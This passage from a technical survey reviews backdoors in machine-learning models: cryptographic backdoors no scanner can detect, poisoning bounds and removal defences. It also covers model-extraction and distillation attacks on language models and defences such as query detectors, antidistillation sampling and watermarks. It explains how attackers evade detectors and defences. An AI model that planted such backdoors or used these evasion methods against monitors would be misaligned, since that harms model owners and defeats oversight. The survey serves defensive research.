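These defences assume that the defender trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

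The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The company builds the check into the model, which treats one part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the normal answer. An inspector who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference from a clean model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they underlie much of cryptography. An inspector who can read the parameters might notice the signature check, but still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor.

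The second construction stays hidden from an inspector who sees the architecture, parameters, training data and random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. One version, for a network of cosine functions, relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. Another version, for a ReLU network, relies on the difficulty of finding a small hidden pattern in noisy data, which theorists relate to the planted clique problem.

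If these assumptions hold, every efficient scanner has an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on such models, because its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by only a negligible amount. Tuning the scanner on more models doesn't help. The construction also undermines tests of robustness to adversarial inputs, because a company could deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial version close by.

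The strongest result covers the narrowest case, networks with one hidden layer whose random first layer is left untrained. Developers normally go on to train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that training. Anyone who compares one altered application with the original can also learn the trigger, because the company adds the same key to every input. The signature version avoids this weakness and works with any classifier. It can also survive further training, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild a network so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent, the usual training method, no longer changes it.

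### Whether poisoned data can hide a backdoor as well

Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that an attacker who only poisons data would not achieve the same secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this for attackers who act only through labels. A backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker's model learns the rule by training on 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore could not install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

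Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the attackers' models learned it with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It assumes that the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. A defender might collect these after an incident, but is unlikely to have them before one. Kaneko also tried obtaining examples with an existing tool that searches a model for its trigger. This worked when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but with ten strings most runs failed to learn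 the rule from 10,000 examples. The theorem does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a contractor's backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's answers over many inputs close to the given one. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the averaging distance. An attacker who knows that distance can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs.

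Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, query the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and true prices rise in a nearly straight line with floor area. To price a house of 100 square metres, the defender asks the model to price two other sizes chosen at random. If it answers 120,000 dollars for 60 square metres and 160,000 for 80, extending the line gives 200,000 for 100. The defender never uses the model's own answer for 100 square metres. An attacker who wants the model to stay accurate on average can corrupt only a small share of inputs, so random queries usually avoid the corrupted ones. Taking the median of several attempts removes most of the remaining risk.

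This method needs no assumption about how the attacker built the model, so it covers backdoors from both poisoned data and a malicious trainer. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a few samples, but must know how the inputs are distributed and assume that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function, a polynomial, or a rule on strings of bits that a shallow decision tree could express.

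Extending a line magnifies errors, and the magnification grows with the number of features. To guarantee accuracy within $\delta$, the basic theorem requires the original model to be accurate within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of features. For example, to guarantee house prices within 1,000 dollars using 100 features, the original model would have to be accurate within 50 cents on most houses. A second theorem reduces the magnification if errors in the true prices are random rather than malicious. The researchers call their results preliminary, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or text follow patterns as simple as these.

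Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than a general scanner. Their defender has a particular input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. They describe the problem as a game. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and a distribution $D$ of inputs, and then receives a trigger $x^*$ drawn at random from $D$. The attacker must produce a backdoored function $f^*$ of the same class such that

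$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender gets either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which pair it has. The defender may read the function's full description.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender uses the model's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious one, repeating this and taking a majority vote to make the prediction reliable. The defender then compares the prediction with the model's actual answer. The method fails for a very flexible class because the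 attacker can change one answer without changing the others.

Rare backdoors are easier to defend against here, whereas under the spectral condition they are harder. When a backdoor affects fewer inputs, the defender's random samples are less likely to include corrupted answers. For large neural networks, though, $d$ is so large that the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors.

Defence is harder when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, and for some classes that are harder to learn. But if cryptographers' assumptions about obfuscation (scrambling a program to hide its workings) are correct, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so presumably no efficient defence works for every possible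 network either. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend.

The attacker in this game may change the model in any way, including by training it on poisoned data, but must work with a randomly chosen trigger. If attackers could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results do not directly apply to them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, while nature determines the true answers.

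### Detectors of adversarial inputs

Because classifiers that resist adversarial inputs are hard to build, many researchers have tried to detect and reject such inputs instead. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

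To see why, suppose an attacker has moved a clean picture of a cat by at most $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered picture for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the original classifier's label for it. At least one such image exists, because the clean picture is within that distance and a good detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the clean picture. The detector is robust at that distance and would have rejected the image if the original classifier had mislabeled it, so the returned label must be "cat".

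The search could take an impossibly long time, so it isn't a practical way to build a classifier, but the proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector withstands changes of up to 8 brightness levels in every pixel, as claimed, then there is a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4, which a reader can compare with the best existing classifiers. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way and found that the claims for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond the state of the art.

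This is a strong reason to doubt those 12 claims but does not refute them. The existing classifiers run in a reasonable time and the implied ones do not, so detection could still be easier than robust classification if computing time is what limits robust classification. But the implied classifier would need no more training data than the detector, so a breakthrough in detection would also show that the available data is enough for robust classification. The check is harder to apply to language models because it compares attacks by their distance from a clean input, and a hostile prompt written from scratch has no clean input to measure from.

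## Laboratory experiments on copying a model from its answers

The proofs do not tell a company how many answers would pass a skill on to a surrogate that already knows something, so researchers find out by experiment. They choose a set of queries, record the target's answers, train a surrogate on the pairs, and score it on inputs held out from the training. With $N$ queries, the training step is

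$$\hat{f}=\arg\min_{g\in H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(g(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the set of models the attacker could train, and $L$ measures how far a candidate model's answer is from the target's. Zhao and colleagues define the attack this way for language models, and the formula applies equally well to image classifiers.

Researchers usually train the model they copy themselves, because copying a live service may infringe its owner's rights and the owner can change the model halfway through the experiment. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Of these, 38 attacked models trained on the CIFAR-10 images, and none attacked a vision transformer, one of the designs that now classify those images best.

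### Subtracting what the attacker already had

A surrogate can agree with the target without having learned anything from it, because both are good at the task. Jagielski and colleagues measured this with a target that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The simulated attacker had 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection. The researchers trained one surrogate on ImageNet's own labels and another of the same design on the target's answers, and scored each on its top five predictions per photograph.

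| Surrogate trained on | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public labels | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| The target's answers | 94.3% | 96.2% |

The first surrogate had never seen an answer from the target, yet its fidelity was 95.1%. Only the last 1.1 points can count as copied. For accuracy, the same correction is easiest to read as a share of the gap closed:

$$\frac{\text{surrogate}-\text{baseline}}{\text{target}-\text{baseline}}$$

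The target scored 97.2%, so its answers closed about 16% of the gap between the public-label surrogate and the target.

The baseline should be the best score the attacker could have reached without the target. An attacker with a million photographs and no labels would have a much lower baseline, so the target's answers would add much more. If the attacker starts from a capable open model, that model's score has to be subtracted from the copy's score.

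### Copying text services with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to text in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Their targets were versions of BERT, Google's publicly released language model, each trained further for one task. The attacker also started from BERT but had no examples of the task, and sent the target either random strings of words or real Wikipedia passages with scrambled questions.

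One task was to find the answer to a question in a passage, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words of the answer matched the correct one. The target scored 90.6. After 87,599 queries, costing an estimated $115, a surrogate trained only on random words scored 79.1, and one trained on Wikipedia passages scored 86.1. Hiding the target's probabilities made little difference on the tasks where the researchers tried it. For example, the surrogate's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 77.8% to 77.1%.

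The results look weaker on a harder task, answering yes or no to a question about a passage. The target was right 76.1% of the time and the surrogate 66.8%, or 88% as often. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%, so the surrogate closed only a third of the gap between that baseline and the target. Fifty times as many queries, which cost about $516, raised the surrogate's accuracy to 72.7% and closed three-quarters of the gap.

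Fidelity depended heavily on the test questions. In the passage task, the surrogate trained on Wikipedia text matched the target with a score of 86.6 on real questions but only 59.2 on new scrambled ones, although it had trained on scrambled questions. The target's answers to scrambled questions seem partly arbitrary, because five targets that differed only in their random seeds matched each other with scores of 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on scrambled ones.

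Krishna and colleagues also tried a surrogate that did not start from a pretrained language model. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but no more than 58.9 when the questions were scrambled. Pretraining helps a surrogate learn more from each stolen answer. Subtracting a starting score doesn't capture this help, because BERT cannot do the task until somebody trains its last layer.

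### Imitating chatbots

By early 2023, developers were training open chatbots on ChatGPT's answers, and some of the results seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether they were in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with checkable answers, such as factual questions and programming, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers barely narrowed the gap with ChatGPT, and some imitators did worse than the models they had started from. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Imitation did work when the training answers focused on the task being tested.

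Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, produced much larger gains in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller open models on them. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had R1's full working. One surrogate, built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without showing it R1's working.

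In *s1*, also from 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 questions, with working and answers from a Google model that displayed its reasoning. They started from a version of the same Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 59.6% |

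The AIME has 30 problems, so the first row shows a rise from 8 correct answers to 17. Two of the nine extra correct answers came from a technique that makes the model work longer, not from the training. If DeepSeek's surrogate also started at roughly 26.7%, it gained about 46 percentage points.

These are gains in ability on tests with checkable answers, which the 2023 imitators mostly failed to make. The two findings are compatible, since the 2025 experiments concentrated on mathematics and similar problems, and imitation focused on a narrow range of tasks had already worked in 2023. The 2025 experiments also started with far stronger models, which could learn a method from the written working as well as an answer. Their results contradict the general claim that imitators learn only style.

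It is less clear how much of the gain was copied. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their starting model had learned to reason during pretraining and that the 1,000 examples mainly activated that ability. If so, worked solutions from another source might have done nearly as well. To find out, an evaluator would need a surrogate trained on such solutions. The headline results are also all accuracies, which don't measure whether the surrogates make their teachers' mistakes.

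### Fidelity against queries

Scoring an attack at only one number of queries can make it look weak or highly effective. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks that use explanations, which some services provide to show why a model made a decision. They recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. When two attacks are compared, everything except the explanation should stay the same.

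Here is such a plot with invented numbers. The horizontal axis shows queries, with each step ten times the last, and the vertical axis shows fidelity. Both curves start at 50%, the surrogate's agreement with the target before any queries. The curve for an attacker who sees only labels rises to 60% at 1,000 queries, 75% at 10,000 and 85% at 100,000, then flattens and reaches 88% at a million. The curve for an attacker who also sees explanations climbs sooner, to 75% at 1,000 queries and 85% at 10,000, then flattens and ends at 90%.

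With a million queries, the explanations raise fidelity by only two points. But they cut the number of queries needed to reach 85% fidelity from 100,000 to 10,000. The second comparison would matter much more to a provider that limits each account to 20,000 queries, because a single account could reach 85% only with the explanations.

The comparison may change again if researchers count how many times the provider runs the model, because some explanation methods run it many times to answer one request. If each explanation takes 50 runs, the 10,000 requests require 500,000 runs, five times the 100,000 needed for the plain queries. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they count requests or model runs.

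A real case in their review can be read in the same two ways, with accuracy in place of fidelity. An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 81.13% accuracy with 20 million queries. A version that also received gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries and 91.61% with 20 million. The benefit of gradients can be reported as seven-eighths fewer queries for the same accuracy, or as about ten percentage points more accuracy for the same number of queries.

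### Choices that inflate or hide an attack's strength

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tried 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers to see which choices affect fidelity. One is the target's accuracy. When the surrogate used the target's design and 45,000 of its training images, fidelity was 90.6% for a target with 91.8% accuracy and 96.8% for one with 97.1%. Surrogates learn a target's correct answers more easily than its mistakes. In one case, they repeated 98.4% of the correct answers and 21.1% of the wrong ones. A researcher can therefore report higher fidelity by choosing a more accurate target.

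Fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, although the three researchers describe that accuracy as limiting it. In the clothing experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target was about 90% accurate, but fidelity reached 93.7% when the surrogate had the target's starting values and order of training data.

Pretraining can inflate the results too. One surrogate in *Attackers Can Do Better* was 96.7% accurate, three points better than its target. The surrogate started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, while the target did not. The attacker also queried the target with the target's own training images, for which its answers were probably close to the true labels. The attacker ended up with a good classifier, but little of its accuracy may have come from the target. Of the 47 papers in the earlier review, 29 don't report whether the surrogate was pretrained.

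Other choices make attacks look weaker than they are. Researchers who gave the attacker no real images often used millions of queries, which suggests that a modest limit on queries per account would stop the attack. Oliynyk and colleagues instead made images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and sent only the most informative ones. They reached 78.5% accuracy with 10,000 queries. One earlier attack used 20 million queries to reach about the same accuracy, and another reached 88% with 8 million. Researchers call these attacks "data-free", but the term is loose here because Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real images.

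An attacker without real test images can also misjudge a surrogate's fidelity. After 1,000 queries with generated images, one surrogate had 88.7% fidelity on held-out generated images but 65.9% on real ones. Attackers with real images more varied than the target's underestimated fidelity, and one measured 76.0% when the actual figure was 87.8%.

Few published attacks can be compared, because researchers can set up their experiments in so many ways. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers by what the attacker knows about the target's data, design and outputs, which gives 24 combinations. The most common combination appeared in at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations appeared in none. Comparisons of how well adversarial inputs transfer from surrogate to target are even less reliable, because the papers allowed very different changes to an image. The maximum ranged from 0.01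 in one paper to 0.90 in another, and larger changes fool almost any model more easily.

### What a copy costs

The most important measure for a thief is the cost of copying the target model divided by the cost of getting an equally good model without it. The cost of copying is fairly easy to estimate, as the price of the queries plus the cost of training the surrogate. Published comparisons tend to be misleading about the cost of the alternative.

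Krishna and colleagues estimated that copying their question-answering model cost $115. The relevant comparison is the cost of collecting 87,599 questions with correct answers, which the attacker avoided. Jagielski and colleagues mention a language model with 340 million parameters whose training run cost $61,000, about 500 times as much as the copy, but that is a poor comparison because owner and attacker both started from BERT, which was free.

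For a frontier model, the ratio of the attack's cost to the cost of training can change greatly depending on which training cost is used. Suppose an attacker buys 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens, for a total of $40,000 (all prices in this example are invented). If the target cost $100 million to train, the ratio is 0.04%, but that figure would be right only if the attacker obtained the whole model. If the attacker copied only its mathematical ability, and could have trained an open model to the same level in mathematics for $2 million, the ratio is 2%, or 50 times higher.

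Outsiders seldom know either cost. The price of the final training run leaves out the work of finding a good design and training method, which Jagielski and colleagues note often costs more than the run itself. Matching a model without copying it may also not be possible at any known price. When DeepSeek trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning instead, it performed well below the distilled version, and that result doesn't show how much closing the gap would have cost.

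Oliynyk and colleagues regard the price of a model as an open question. For now, they suggest relating the number of queries to the size of the target model or its training set. This works for CIFAR-10, which is known to have 50,000 training images, but developers of frontier models rarely publish either size.

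## Laboratory tests of defences against copying

A provider can try to prevent copying by refusing suspicious queries or by altering its answers so that a surrogate learns less from them. It can also prepare to prove a theft afterwards, by hiding a signal in the answers that a surrogate will inherit or by examining a finished model for signs of copying. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences of these four kinds in a benchmark called MEA-Bench, with a separate measure of success for each kind:

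| Kind of defence | Works on | Measure of success | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detector | Incoming queries | Shares of attack and honest traffic flagged | MMD, PRADA, SEAT |
| Antidistillation | Answers | Drop in the surrogate's accuracy or fidelity | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting |
| Provenance signal | Answers, then the surrogate | Strength of the signal in the surrogate | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity |
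| Lineage test | A finished model | How well scores separate copies from unrelated models | DuFFin |

A defence can do well on its own measure and still fail to protect the owner. For example, a hidden signal may prove that a model was stolen, but the thief still has the copy.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

MEA-Bench first compares attacks without any defence. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that the simulated attacker could access only by sending and receiving text. Every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, and each attack had 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks took their queries directly from a shared pool, which was 80% prompts from real chatbot users and 20% questions from public datasets.

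Accuracy is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Fidelity is the average BERTScore over 3,000 other prompts. BERTScore uses a language model to compare two texts, and the researchers rescaled it so that unrelated texts score around 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Attack | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SeqKD | On the target's answers as they are | 61.10% | 0.337 |
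| Model Leeching | On short answers parsed from replies to templated prompts | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to a SeqKD surrogate's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| QEDKS | On answers to templated and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | By comparing the target's answers with its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Against a second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 |

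SeqKD and Model Leeching are nearly equal in accuracy but differ widely in fidelity, because Model Leeching keeps only the answer and its surrogate therefore writes quite differently from the target. GAD has the lowest average accuracy of the six but the highest score in arithmetic, 86.05%.

None of these figures shows how much a surrogate copied, because MEA-Bench gives neither accuracy nor fidelity for the small Llama model before training. Results with other numbers of queries suggest that the surrogates copied little. The researchers also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.70% with 100 queries, 61.10% with 1,000 and 60.54% with 10,000. Only SODA improved steadily, by about half a point in total. After 100 queries, all four surrogates had a fidelity between 0.337 and 0.350, which is probably close to the untrained model's.

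More queries sometimes made the copy worse. With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's fidelity fell to 0.139, and 46% of the four-word sequences in its surrogate's answers were repeats, up from 12%. This may reflect a fault in the training rather than a limit on what a surrogate can learn from the answers, since the researchers did not retune the surrogate's main training settings for each query budget.

The default of 1,000 queries also limits what the tests of defences can show. DeepSeek used about 800 times as many examples to distil R1, and the 1,000 examples that were enough in *s1* included long step-by-step reasoning. If a surrogate learns almost nothing from its queries, there is little copying for a defence to prevent, and a hidden signal is unlikely to pass into the surrogate.

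Small differences also deserve little weight, because MEA-Bench reports only one result per condition, without error bars. The undefended SeqKD surrogate scores 61.10% in one experiment and 58.29% in another, although both appear to use the same models, attack and budget.

### Watching the queries

PRADA, an early detector designed for image classifiers, measures the distances between a customer's queries and raises an alarm if those distances don't follow the bell-shaped distribution expected of honest use. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tried it on text, where it performed about as well as random guessing, raising alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

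Their own detector compares a batch of queries with past honest traffic:

1. Use a language model to turn each past query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together.
2. Draw two batches of honest queries and measure the distance between the batches. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances.
4. Collect a window of 1,500 new queries and measure its average distance from 20 honest batches.
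5. Flag the window if that distance is above the threshold.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If $k$ is a measure of similarity between two queries, and $X$ and $Y$ are the two batches, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\text{avg}\,k(x,x')+\text{avg}\,k(y,y')-2\,\text{avg}\,k(x,y)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. Comparing two honest batches then gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. An attacker's templated queries might have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.25 to honest queries. Comparing them with an honest batch then gives 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4.

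An attacker can weaken this signal by mixing in ordinary queries. The expected value shrinks with the square of the attacker's share of the window, so if that share is only 5%, the 0.4 in the example becomes 0.001.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested a detector on 14 pairings of attack and honest traffic. It flagged every window of queries that came entirely from an attacker and 0.3% of honest windows. It also flagged 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries were the attacker's, and 59.0% of those in which a twentieth were. In many pairings, though, the two kinds of traffic were fairly easy to tell apart. In some, the honest users of a service that classifies film reviews sent film reviews, while the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia. An attacker's questions stand out less on a general chatbot, because its customers ask about many subjects.

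MEA-Bench shows how much this matters. It ran the MMD detector, PRADA and SEAT, another detector, on windows of 50 queries:

| Detector | SeqKD windows flagged | QEDKS windows flagged | Honest windows flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

QEDKS generated 997 of its 1,000 queries from templates and follow-ups, which made it detectable. SeqKD's queries came mostly from real users, so a detector that flagged them would presumably flag real users too. Larger windows might help, but an attacker using one account and only 1,000 queries would finish before filling the first 1,500-query window. The false positive rates are nearly useless, because zero alarms in four windows is compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%.

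Even the better-measured rate of 0.3% would produce many false alarms at a large service. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the detector checks one window from each account, it will flag about 30 honest accounts for every attacker's account.

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who knew about the detector and chose queries that resembled honest ones. On one task, this cut detection from 84% to 70% when the attacker sent a twentieth of the traffic, but made no difference at a tenth or more. It also lowered the attacker's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. The result is encouraging, but the researchers point out that a stronger attacker could look for queries that are both ordinary and informative. Karchmer's theorem implies that, for some models, no efficient detector could catch every such attacker.

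The detector also depends on the provider having a clean record of honest traffic. When 5% of that record secretly came from attackers, the detector flagged 62.7% of the windows of honest traffic.

### Answers that teach less

Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the target less likely to give answers that would help a surrogate learn. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, express the principle as

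$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;e^{-\lambda\,v(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the probability that the undefended target gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence, and $v$ is how useful the answer is for training a surrogate. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate and estimates $v$ as the amount by which one training step on $y$ would reduce the small model's errors. The provider applies the rule one token at a time.

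Suppose the target assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two possible next tokens. The first has a value of 2 to a surrogate and the second has a value of 0. With $\lambda=0.5$, the defence multiplies 0.6 by $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.22, and leaves 0.4 unchanged. Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities are 36% and 64%. The answer can still be correct, but it is now more likely to contain the token that is less useful for training the surrogate.

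In most tests of such defences, the attacker trains the surrogate on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues also tested an attacker who gives more weight to useful answers, identifying them with a set of solved problems kept aside. This attacker sends no extra queries. The target was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the surrogate had 3 billion parameters, and the test was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths word problems. The researchers compared ADS with their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation and blends the target's token probabilities with those of a weaker model.

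| Defence | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, adaptive weights | Time to generate answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

ADS lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 23 points when the attacker was ordinary but by only about five when the attacker was adaptive, roughly as much as it lowered the target's own accuracy. The weighting did not improve a surrogate trained on undefended answers, so the adaptive attacker's gain came from undoing the defence and not from the extra solved problems. The researchers consider this a weak form of adaptation, and a determined attacker might recover more of the lost accuracy.

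Answers altered by ADS often contain long repetitions, such as the word "raid" many times in a row. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that an attacker can undo much of the reported protection just by deleting repeated passages. Allouah and colleagues recovered only 2.6 points with a similar filter, perhaps because theirs discarded the whole answer whenever it found a fault.

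*Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2026 paper on antidistillation, argues that a practical defence must be hard to notice and work without knowledge of the attacker's surrogate. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) is sensitive even to the provider's choice of stand-in for that surrogate. When Allouah and colleagues used a smaller stand-in without adjusting the defence's strength, the target's accuracy dropped to 21.4%. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its stylistic changes survive rewriting by DIPPER, a paraphrasing program from 2023, but it treats DIPPER as a weaker attack than rewriting by a modern language model.

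### What honest users lose

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured both sides of the bargain for nine ways of altering answers. The target was Qwen3-14B and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts and used every answer as it came. These are the strongest setting of each method and the removal of written working, scored on competition mathematics:

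| Alteration | Surrogate's accuracy | Target's accuracy for users |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing | 69.4% | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | about 60% |
| Cutting answers at 512 tokens | 64.4% | about 68% |
| Removing the working | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Deliberately giving wrong answers harmed users more than it harmed the surrogate. Paraphrasing offered no protection in mathematics and reduced the target's score in programming by about a tenth. Only removing the working had a large effect, and only in mathematics; in programming, the surrogate scored slightly higher than it did without the defence.

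Deleting the reasoning after the model has finished should not change its final answer, so the drop from 78.4% to 12.6% suggests that the procedure damaged many of the answers or that the scoring program could not read them. Jiang attributes the drop to the loss of the reasoning. If the answers were damaged, the experiment overstates both the accuracy lost by hiding the reasoning and the protection gained. The surrogate's 31.4% was also below the score of the model it started from, and an attacker who noticed this could go back to that model.

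Other evidence does support the idea that much of what a surrogate learns comes from written working. Allouah and colleagues trained a small open model on written working from three commercial models, and it solved 52–55% of the GSM8K problems. When trained on questions and final answers alone, it solved 3.4%. Commercial providers often show a summary instead of the full working, but the surrogate also learned a useful amount from the summaries.

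Accuracy can also miss a loss that users would notice. Trace Rewriting edits a model's working before users see it. Its developers reported that it cut a surrogate's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% and slightly improved the target's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median length of the working had fallen from 240 words to two, so a customer could not use it to check a calculation.

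MEA-Bench tested alterations of this kind on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen target and found small, inconsistent effects. The largest was a drop of 3.5 points, from 63.3% to 59.8%, when ADS was used against QEDKS. With SeqKD, the three defences caused drops of 0.3 to 1.1 points, and ADS slightly improved the SODA surrogate. These results are weak evidence against the defences, because the SeqKD surrogate had hardly learned to imitate the target even without a defence (its fidelity was −0.019).

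In all three sets of experiments, alterations that kept answers useful gave little protection against copying, although only Allouah and colleagues let the attacker adapt to an antidistillation defence. Their results are consistent with ADS making copying somewhat less effective, but not with a large reduction. Withholding the working is the most promising alteration, but neither DistillGuard nor MEA-Bench tested it against an adaptive attacker. Allouah and colleagues cite an attack that trains a separate model to reconstruct the working from summaries.

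### Signals that a surrogate inherits

A provider can also watermark its answers with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the target slightly favours the green ones. A surrogate trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, which is why researchers call such a watermark "radioactive".

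To test a suspect model, the owner has it write some text and counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and the text has $T$ tokens, a model that never saw the watermark should produce about $\gamma T$ of them. The test measures how far the actual count $G$ is above that:

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

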